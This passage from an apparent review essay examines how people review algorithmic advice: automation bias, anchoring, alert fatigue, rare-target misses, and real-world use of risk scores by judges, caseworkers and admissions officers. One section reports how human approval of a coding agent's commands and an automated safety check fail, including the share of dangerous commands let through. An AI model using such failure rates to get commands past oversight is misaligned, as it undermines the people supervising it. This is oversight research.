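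People may also follow a computer because they think it knows better than they do. Aviation Today lists this as one explanation for the simulator results and compares the computer to an authority figure. To test this explanation, an experimenter needs to give people equally good advice from a machine and from a person.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people an online prediction task and let them choose a recommendation from an algorithm or from another participant who was just as accurate. Participants chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time and stayed closer to its recommendations than to the other person's. They seemed to defer to the algorithm, but because they chose their own adviser, those who took its advice may already have been more inclined to follow algorithms.

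Sele and Chugunova also tested the effect of human oversight. Some participants had to accept the algorithm's recommendation as it stood, while others could adjust it. Being able to adjust it made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but their adjustments made the decisions less accurate. Participants were least likely to intervene when a recommendation was most inaccurate, so they chose when to intervene worse than they would have at random.

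This seems to conflict with Skitka's scenarios, where people showed no preference for the computer. One difference is that Skitka told her participants exactly how often each source was right. Deference to a machine may matter most when people have to guess how accurate each source is, as reviewers of opaque scores often do.

### Seeing the number first

Anchoring is the tendency for a first number to pull later estimates towards it, even when people know they should make up their own minds. Sign-off seems likely to produce it, because the reviewer usually sees the score before forming an opinion.

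An example is RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. It gives its assessment, and officials then press one button to validate it or another to modify it. They agree with it 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it predicts will reoffend go on to do so. The agreement rate doesn't show why they agree. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that the system's assessment anchors the officials because they never have to state a judgment of their own.

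The researchers designed two experiments, modelled on RisCanvi, to separate anchoring from deference. They varied whether participants saw the advice before or after judging the case. If anchoring is the problem, wrong advice should do less harm to people who have already recorded their own judgment. If people treat the machine as an authority, they should defer to it in either order.

Recording a judgment first does not make bad advice harmless. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, then saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts were often no better than the first, and some were worse. The estimated effect was very large but very uncertain (odds ratio 46, confidence interval 6 to 5,868). It also groups physicians who ignored the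 bad answer and kept their diagnosis, as a good reviewer should, with those who were misled and did worse.

### Attention after long reliable service

Parasuraman and Manzey emphasise attention. In the studies they reviewed, complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Skitka's simulator fits this description, since the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges did not. Although the aid could have freed attention for steering, the students who had it steered no better than the others and reported just as much effort.

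On this account, a system's reliability is part of the danger, because each time people check and find nothing wrong, they learn to see checking as a waste of time. Experiments on monitoring support this: people are much less complacent when a system's reliability varies than when it stays constant. Both beginners and experts are susceptible, and practice does not remove the problem.

Drifting attention should get worse after a long run without errors, whereas someone who simply wants to save effort could stop checking from the start. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues used a design suited to testing this difference, in which the automation worked correctly many times before it first failed. They also linked wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

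Other experiments provide less evidence about drift. Dratsch's radiologists all saw ten correct suggestions first, so there was no comparison group for measuring the effect of those suggestions. Skitka spread the aid's failures over all eight trials. Her students made many errors even without a long period in which the aid worked perfectly, so drifting attention cannot be the whole explanation.

### When people reject good advice

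People can also trust automated advice too little. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who have seen an algorithm make an error tend to discount its forecasts, even when it still outperforms the human alternative. They called this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues found instead that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion appears in roughly 75 percent of studies on the topic and is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

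These findings are compatible with automation bias, because aversion depends on seeing the error. A student who never looked at the gauges had no more reason to lose trust in the aid than a caseworker who never learns what happened to a family has to lose trust in a score. The same reviewer could follow a system too readily for years and then, after one conspicuous failure, not readily enough. In signal detection terms, the failure would change the reviewer's response bias but not their sensitivity.

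Expertise has a similarly mixed effect. The most experienced of Dratsch's radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, presumably because they could see more in the image, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The pilots who shut down the engine knew the correct procedure, and a 20-hour course did not prevent the physicians in Pakistan from doing worse with bad advice. Expertise seems to protect people when it gives them strong evidence of their own about the case and they consult it, and to protect them less when it consists of knowing the rules or knowing that AI makes mistakes.

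The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, gave the model too little weight relative to their own reading. The different tasks may explain part of the difference. Agarwal's radiologists estimated probabilities, which can shift slightly, while Dratsch's had to choose a grade, and a slight influence can change the choice of someone hesitating between two grades. But slight influence alone can't explain a fall from 80 to 20 percent. Agarwal's radiologists also saw fifty examples of a real model's output before they began, whereas Dratsch's saw ten suggestions that were all correct, so the two groups may have expected very different error rates.

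### What a laboratory task cannot show

Experimenters plant many errors because an experiment with a realistic number would take too long. In Dratsch's experiment, 30 percent of the suggestions in the later cases were wrong. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists would grade about 62 percent of mammograms correctly. If only 3 percent of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded to them in the same way, they would grade about 78 percent correctly. They might well respond differently, though, since people could become less watchful when errors are rarer and catch a smaller share of them.

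Planted errors may also differ from real ones. A researcher has to choose mistakes that a competent person could recognise, or the experiment would only measure ignorance. A real model may fail on the cases that people also find difficult, or because of a fault in its data that a reviewer cannot see in the file. Experiments like Skitka's show that people overlook errors they could have caught, but not how many of a real system's errors people could catch.

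The experiments also have lower stakes than real work, since no patient suffers if a physician misdiagnoses a fictitious case. People might be more careful at work, where they could harm someone or lose their job, or less careful after a thousand similar cases. They also know their cases, colleagues and local rules much better than a participant who is new to the task. In a field experiment with 19,545 college applications, Lee and colleagues found little evidence that showing admissions officers a more favourable score raised an applicant's chance of admission.

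## Alert queues: volume, rare cases and time

Most experiments on automated advice leave out the queue that a working reviewer has to get through. The length of the queue and the rarity of real problems in it can change a reviewer's decisions, whatever the reviewer thinks of the score.

### Time per case

The agency in the worked example had 585 alerts to review. At six minutes each, they take 58.5 hours, about a week and a half of full-time work for one person. The 495 harmless cases take up 49.5 of those hours, or about 85 percent. The agency therefore spends 39 minutes on review for every real problem in the queue, which could still be worthwhile if the problem is a child in danger.

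Suppose the agency then takes on ten times as many cases without hiring anyone. The reviewer now has 5,850 alerts to read in the same 58.5 hours, or 36 seconds for each. The reviewer could instead keep spending six minutes on each alert and leave 5,265 unread. If the reviewer picked cases at random, about 810 of the 900 real problems would be among the unread alerts. Starting with the highest scores would probably find more of the problems, but then the score alone would determine what happens to nine alerts in ten.

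Thirty-six seconds is rarely enough to open and read a file. A reviewer without time to read it knows only the score and so adds nothing to it, even though the agency can truthfully say that the evidence was available.

ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported an extreme case in 2023. The health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to find claims where the treatment did not match the diagnoses it accepted for that treatment, and its doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents obtained by ProPublica showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At six minutes a claim, it would have taken 30,000 hours. An average over batches doesn't show how long a doctor looked at any particular claim, but nobody could read 300,000 files in 100 hours. Cigna called the reporting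 biased and incomplete, saying that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

### When real problems are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in a series of pictures. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Each of the twelve people in the last condition searched 2,000 pictures, only about 20 of which contained a tool.

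*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no consistent effect on people's sensitivity, but it shifted their response bias by about 1.8 standard deviations, so that they wanted more evidence before reporting a target. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which often means that weaker results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons were also left out because they lacked the necessary data.

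Wanting more evidence when a disease is rare is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a certain shadow is nine times as common on X-rays of people with cancer as on those of people without it. By the odds rule, the shadow means a 90 percent chance of cancer if half the patients have the disease, but only about 8 percent if one in a hundred does. Wanting more evidence becomes a problem when a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the radiologist should report even an 8 percent chance.

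Radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare among the mammograms they read. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. At that pace, about 1 percent of the mammograms that the fourteen radiologists read showed cancer, and none of them reported recognising a test case. Nine months after the last test case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, while the service had missed 30 percent of the same cancers in the clinic. Seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed were found by all six readers.

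The clinic and the session differed in more than the number of cancers. In the session, radiologists could flag a doubtful image without sending a healthy woman for further tests, which might have made them readier to flag. They raised false alarms on 27 percent of the healthy images in the session and 20 percent in the clinic, although this difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues answer that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. No hospital could run an experiment that changed only the number of cancers, because its radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer.

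It is less clear how far the effect extends to caseworkers who read files, partly because they seldom learn quickly how a case turned out. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, the effect appeared among 106 people who got such feedback but not reliably among 98 who didn't. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even shift the other way and count more things as problems when problems become rarer. A fraud investigator who sees little fraud might then begin to treat untidy paperwork as suspicious. However, the radiologists in the clinic missed many cancers even though they would not normally learn of a miss straight away.

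Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people. If they are right, encouraging reviewers to flag more freely would not help much, because a reviewer whose mind is wandering has not weighed the evidence.

Risk scoring makes real problems more common in the reviewer's queue than among all cases. In the worked example, they make up 1 percent of all cases but 15.4 percent of alerts, so the reviewer has an easier search than someone who reads everything. Lowering the threshold reduces this advantage. Suppose the agency lowers it until the queue contains 98 of the 100 real problems instead of 90, along with 3,960 harmless cases. If the reviewer missed 10 percent of the real problems in the old queue and misses 20 percent in the new one, the agency will find about 78 real problems instead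 of 81, after reading seven times as many files.

Some kinds of problem are also much rarer than problems in general. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players search luggage for banned items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The researcher Stephen Mitroff points out that cancer may be present in one mammogram in a hundred, while a particular sign of it is ten times rarer. Reviewers who are good at spotting the usual kind of benefit fraud could similarly overlook an unusual one.

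### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to fewer alerts, or with less thought, as alerts mount up and most prove useless. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes. One is overload, when people have too much work or must spend too much effort telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, when people have seen the same alert so often that they stop responding. Overload could affect a new employee on a busy first day, but desensitisation takes time to develop.

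Consultants and software companies commonly say that 90 to 95 percent of banks' money-laundering alerts are false positives, a higher share than in the worked example. This is a rough industry estimate, and some of the companies that repeat it sell products to reduce false positives. The figure also depends on the reviewers, since an alert usually counts as false if the bank's staff close it without reporting it to the authorities. If hurried staff closed valid alerts, the system would look less accurate than it is.

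Hospital staff also struggle with the number of alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10, and felt they had become less vigilant. The nurses with more alerts may have had sicker patients or busier wards, which could explain part of the difference. In the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts found mainly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. Some staff had switched the alarms off.

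Timing matters as well as volume. A hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described alerts that appeared when the worker opened a patient's chart to do something else. Staff said they quickly dismissed alerts like this. Some also said their alerts were too poor to rely on, and so didn't tire them.

### What an override rate can show

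Override rates for drug-safety alerts can exceed 90 percent in some hospitals, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). In these records, an override means the clinician went ahead despite the alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against treating overrides as proof of fatigue, because the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason for an exception.

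One set of records gives a good idea of how much an overall rate can hide. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers an alert about common anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode it 882 times out of 2,361, or 37 percent. Splitting the alerts by whether the patient had taken such a painkiller before gives a very different picture:

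| | Accepted | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient had taken one before | 567 | 845 | 60% |
| Patient had not | 912 | 37 | 4% |

The clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble could take it again. That isn't always safe, but people who dismissed alerts by reflex would be unlikely to produce such a large difference. The clinicians also overrode the alert less often for patients at greater genetic risk (30 percent, compared with 39 percent for others). The yearly override rate stayed between 34 and 40 percent over the five years, so there is no sign that they grew tired of this alert.

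Requiring a reason for an override does not always show whether the reviewer considered the alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease 742 times out of 1,243, or about 60 percent, and had to choose a reason from a list each time. In 650 of these overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". Any of these could reflect sound clinical judgment or just be the quickest way to close the window, and the choice doesn't show whether the clinician followed through.

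Researchers can identify wrong dismissals when they know the truth about each case. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found 13 cases in which an AI system had correctly marked a cancer and the human second reader dismissed the mark. Most of the missed cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, so the readers may have looked carefully and still judged wrongly.

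### Approving by habit

The quick way to clear a drug alert is usually to override it, but in other queues it is to approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs code for its user and can ask permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic takes such a high rate to suggest that many users click without reading, but the rate could also be appropriate if nearly all of the commands are safe.

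A test with a known answer is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. They rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This fits alert fatigue well, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people.

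The test did not measure how often the testers would reject a safe command, which is also needed to calculate their sensitivity. If they rejected 3 percent of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, compared with 2.33 for the hypothetical reviewers in the earlier table.

Real users might do better than the testers, who knew that somebody was evaluating them but were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. And Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. Plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous. But users also know what they want the program to do, which gives them independent evidence about a plan, while a single command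 in the middle of a long task may mean little to them.

A clinician who dismisses drug alerts by reflex goes against the automated advice, while a programmer who approves every command or an insurance doctor who signs a batch of denials goes along with the system. Automation bias could explain the approvals but not the dismissals. Both make sense if people under pressure do whatever clears the item fastest, which depends largely on the screen's design. In either case, the log shows a decision and the reviewer's name. An institution that judged reviewers by how often they disagreed with the system would give the highest rating to a clinician who dismissed every alert without reading it.

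### Which cases reach a person

Someone must first choose a rule for which cases go to a person. Small technical choices can greatly change the rule's effect. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into 21 topics, using eight setups that differed in things such as the instructions and the answer format. All eight were about equally accurate, each agreeing with human coders on 68 to 70 percent of the questions.

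Yorke then applied the rule that a person should review any output with a score below 0.99. The rule would have sent 0.9 percent of the outputs to a reviewer under one setup and 41 percent under another. One likely reason is that, in some setups, the program could read the score from a point in the text before the model had given its final answer. No reviewers took part, but about 360 of the 1,200 labels were wrong by the human coders' standard, and a reviewer who received 0.9 percent of the outputs could have corrected at most about 11 of them.

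An institution could instead send a person the cases on which several models disagree. This would find some errors that a single score misses. But the eight setups all gave the same wrong label to 191 questions, and a reviewer would never see those. The models' agreement might even make people more confident in those wrong labels.

Reviewers sometimes change which cases reach them. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users may have been tired of the prompts or working somewhere a mistake would do no harm. Either way, their approval rate covers only the prompts they still chose to receive.

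In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to ordinary prompts. Users should see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts should deserve attention. But in the experiment the check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and commands like those would run before anyone saw them.

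## How judges, caseworkers and admissions officers use scores

People in laboratory experiments often follow wrong advice that they could have checked, but professionals who use risk scores in real cases seem much more willing to disagree. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them.

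The effect of scores on decisions is hard to measure outside a laboratory. A judge who detains most defendants with high scores may be following the scores or reacting to the criminal records used to produce them. Researchers therefore look for situations in which the scores change but the cases stay much the same, such as when a new law introduces a scoring tool or a software fault corrupts it. In a few places, they have randomly assigned who sees which score.

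### Bail and sentencing

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters of such tools hoped they would sharply reduce the number of people in jail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and gradually returned to their old habits.

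The reform also set a recommended default for each level of risk. Alex Albright found that judges overrode this default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, as Lee and colleagues report. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely. As a result, the racial gap in detention grew, even though judges were supposed to use their discretion to correct the tool's mistakes.

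Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. Public safety did not improve, although the tool's designers had expected it to. The leniency may have been deliberate, since a judge can accept that young defendants are more likely to reoffend and still think, as many people do, that they deserve less blame.

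A randomised trial can separate the effect of a score from the effect of the case. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran one in which judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool based on nine factors, in a random selection of cases. The assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour. In a later analysis of the trial, they found that the assessment did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following its recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judges.

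Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion about judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which examined whether judges improve bail decisions by overriding an algorithm. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they compared judges who differ in leniency but receive similar cases. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these chose which recommendations to override no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking details. The courts and tools in the two studies differed, so both results may be right. An average over all judges can also hide a few who are very good at overriding.

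Researchers studied Maryland court cases in which people had miscalculated the recommended sentence. The recommendations came from sentencing guidelines rather than a predictive model, but the judges were in a similar position to those reviewing a risk score. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was too low by mistake, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. A judge who thinks most recommended sentences are too long, and shortens all of them, would produce the same pattern without noticing any error, so the finding doesn't show that judges caught the errors that would have harmed defendants.

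Judges also have good reason not to treat these scores as decisive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools whose AUCs were between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend or miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing would give 0.5. Even a tool with an AUC of 0.73 ranks about a quarter of such pairs wrongly.

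### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Researchers had an unusual opportunity to study real scoring errors at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. For about a year and a half after the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a software fault made some displayed scores wrong. The main problem was that database queries returned zeros instead of the correct information about a family.

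In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw for 10,946 reports with scores recalculated later. The two matched exactly for only about 22 percent. The displayed score was too low for 53 percent and too high for 24 percent, though often only slightly. Some of these differences came from changes in information about the adults in a case after the call, rather than from the fault.

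The fault also affected the tool's strongest recommendation. When any child on a report scores at least 18 for risk of removal from home, the tool marks the report for mandatory investigation. A worker then needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had this mark, 1,958 (69 percent) appeared without it.

Workers investigated these reports at about the same rate whether or not the mark appeared. But they had not ignored the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 77 percent of reports that met the standard for the mark, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of other reports, down from 61 percent. The mark alone cannot explain the rise, since it was usually missing. Most of the unmarked reports still had fairly high scores, and the tool may also have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general.

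De-Arteaga and colleagues compared families with similar recalculated scores, taking account of the type of allegation, the month and the worker. The odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated families less often when it was too low.

This result is surprisingly strong, probably because the fault did not affect families at random. The families with understated scores seem to have been in more serious trouble than others with the same recalculated score. After an investigation, the odds that the county would offer them services or reopen an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high. Investigators never see the score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, so it could not have directly influenced this later judgment.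 But nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families whose reports the workers dismissed.

The workers had good evidence besides the score. They knew what the caller had said and could still open the correct records while the tool was reading zeros. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. A worker who has never done the job without a score might not know what to look for in the records.

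Caseworkers may have done less well when the mandatory mark appeared by mistake. They investigated these reports more often than similar reports without the mark, and the investigations led to services less often. This would be a commission error, but only 41 reports were marked by mistake, so the difference could be due to chance.

The fault also lasted a long time. A worker who distrusts a score can investigate the family and move on to the next call without reporting that the score looked wrong. The investigation protects the child in that case but doesn't help fix the software.

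### Racial disparities

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the Allegheny workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical rule in which the tool decides alone and the county investigates every child with a score of 15 or more. The paper uses corrected scores, so the fault does not affect the hypothetical rule. It counts children rather than reports and includes a somewhat different set of cases, so its figures do not match De-Arteaga's.

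| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The racial gap was less than half as wide under the workers as it would have been under the tool. Workers overruled the tool in both directions. They dismissed reports about 22 percent of the Black children who would have been investigated under the tool, and investigated 16 percent of those who would not have been. Supervisors dismissed reports about 21 percent of the children marked for mandatory investigation, even though they had to document their reasons.

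Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors, who described weighing the whole case and adjusting for the tool's limitations. But the gap had been only slightly wider before the tool was introduced, so the workers may mostly have kept deciding as they had before. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced, compared with 15 points for the tool alone.

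A smaller gap in investigation rates may not be better if children in one group are in danger more often, because investigating both groups at the same rate would leave some of those children unprotected. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the tool predicted removals and repeat reports better than the workers did, but argue that the workers had a different goal. A caseworker may want to know whether a child is safe tonight, rather than whether a court will remove the child within two years.

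### What caseworkers said about the scores

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied caseworkers' conversations to learn how they reached their decisions, which decision records do not show. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20, and the researchers transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports.

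The teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report. They looked at the family's history, read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion.

When a score supported a caseworker team's decision, the team said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that it agreed with. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the caseworkers, who had to choose between investigating and dismissing a report. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The teams could have used the removal probabilities on the screen to agree on a threshold for investigating, but the transcripts contain no sign that they did.

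Caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores. When one contradicted the team's decision, they usually kept the decision and tried to explain what was wrong with the score. Some of these explanations were sound. The model did not use the new report, so it could not account for a fresh injury or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. In one case, it had probably counted old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was now staying with a step-parent.

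Other explanations were guesses by caseworkers who did not understand the model. One caseworker supposed that a score was low because the only thing in the family's history was a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used. Without that knowledge, it is hard for caseworkers to adjust for what a model leaves out, because they may correct for something that it never counted.

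Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team took a second look at a child's cuts, which might have come from scratching or from abuse, after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 and contacted colleagues already dealing with the family. Both changes were towards more intervention, as one would expect if caseworkers particularly fear dismissing a report about a child who later comes to harm. Not all of the teams could see a score, so these two changes come from fewer than 207 reports.

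The teams' decisions were not statistically associated with the scores. The caseworkers may have had better information than the model, or they may have missed a danger that it had correctly identified. The transcripts do not record what happened to the families afterwards, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The caseworkers also knew researchers were recording them, and may have taken more care than usual to show they were thinking for themselves.

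### Larger child welfare studies

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see a risk score in their morning meetings but not in the afternoon. The researchers compared the change in morning decisions after the tool was introduced with the change in afternoon decisions, which allows for any difference that already existed between mornings and afternoons. They had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023.

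When the score was available, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation. These effects were small and faded over time, and decisions about higher-risk families did not change. The comparison measures the effect of having the score available, so it includes meetings in which the team may not have looked at it. Vaithianathan works at the Auckland research centre that helped develop Douglas County's tool, though the results do little to promote it.

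In the larger of the Douglas County trials, by contrast, teams with a score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. Agencies using similar tools may therefore differ in whether they respond mainly to low scores or to high ones.

Small changes in decisions can still matter a great deal to children. Haim and Vaithianathan report that in Grimon and Mills's field experiment, *Better Together?*, access to a risk score reduced injuries reported by hospitals and narrowed racial and social disparities in intervention. A score that helps a team choose the right families can prevent harm without much change in the total number of investigations.

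Some agencies also use scores later in the process, when investigators must decide whether maltreatment took place. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) examined 121 counties in eight states and found that such tools reduced confirmed cases by around 1 percent. The reduction was concentrated among children with relatively low risk and among Hispanic and Black children. This is an improvement if investigators stopped confirming weak allegations, but the number of confirmations alone does not show whether they also missed real maltreatment.

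### Two scores for the same applicant

The most direct test of whether a score influences experts comes from university admissions. Lee and colleagues worked with a highly selective US university that had stopped requiring standardised tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its admissions officers had more applications to read and one less way to compare them. The university gave the officers a score for each applicant, from 1 to 10 (highest), based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission.

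Lee and colleagues tested whether officers reject more applicants when shown lower scores. Showing officers falsely low scores would have been unfair to the applicants, so the researchers relied on predictive multiplicity, which means that two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. They trained one model on the previous year's applications and another on the previous two years', using the same kinds of information and the same method for both.

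The models gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants, and those scores differed by an average of about two points on the ten-point scale. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers, who did not know which model it came from. Any systematic difference in admissions between applicants whose higher score was shown and those whose lower score was shown must therefore come from the score itself.

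About 4.4 percent of applicants were admitted when the officers saw the higher of two differing scores, and about 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. Lee and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not consistently grow with the gap between the scores. Lee and colleagues also found no clear effect among applicants with a score of 9 or 10 from at least one model, who already had a better chance of admission.

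The experiment is large and well designed, but it doesn't prove that the score had no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. An increase of one point would raise an applicant's chance from 4 to 5 percent, an improvement of a quarter. The results rule out officers mechanically following the score, but not a moderate influence that would matter to applicants.

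Even if the true effect was zero, there are two possible explanations. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it considerable weight but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. In the second case, a score that was wrong by six points might have misled them. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the officers and the models both saw the applicants' grades, and the models had learned from past admissions decisions.

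The experiment also had no correct answers to judge the officers against. A university might want musicians, future engineers or students from rural schools, and there is no objective list of the people it should admit. Lee and colleagues could therefore test whether the choice of model affected decisions, but not whether officers noticed when a model was wrong. They also could not measure the effect of having a score at all, because every applicant had one from one model or the other.

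### Unemployed people in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what kinds of help they could receive. Clerks could change a person's category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

This looks much more like the behaviour that critics of automated decisions fear. But like any agreement rate, it doesn't show how many of the categories were wrong. A clerk who disagreed with the likely result could also have influenced it earlier by how they recorded a person's answers, and this would not appear as a change of category.

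### Why professionals respond differently

The most important difference is probably whether reviewers have evidence that the model lacked. Admissions officers read recommendation letters and reports from school counsellors, which the models did not have, and hotline workers hear from the caller. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information outside the algorithm. A Polish clerk had less to add if the computer had already used most of what the person said in the interview. But having independent evidence is not enough, because reviewers may not act on it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had accurate gauges and often followed the computer anyway.

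Forming an opinion before seeing the score may also help. Douglas County's teams discussed a report before they opened the score, and Allegheny's caseworkers made a recommendation before they ran the tool. Already having an opinion could protect them from anchoring on the score, but it could also make them too stubborn, and the Douglas transcripts contain signs of both. The order of work can't be the whole explanation, because the admissions officers had the score alongside the application from the start.

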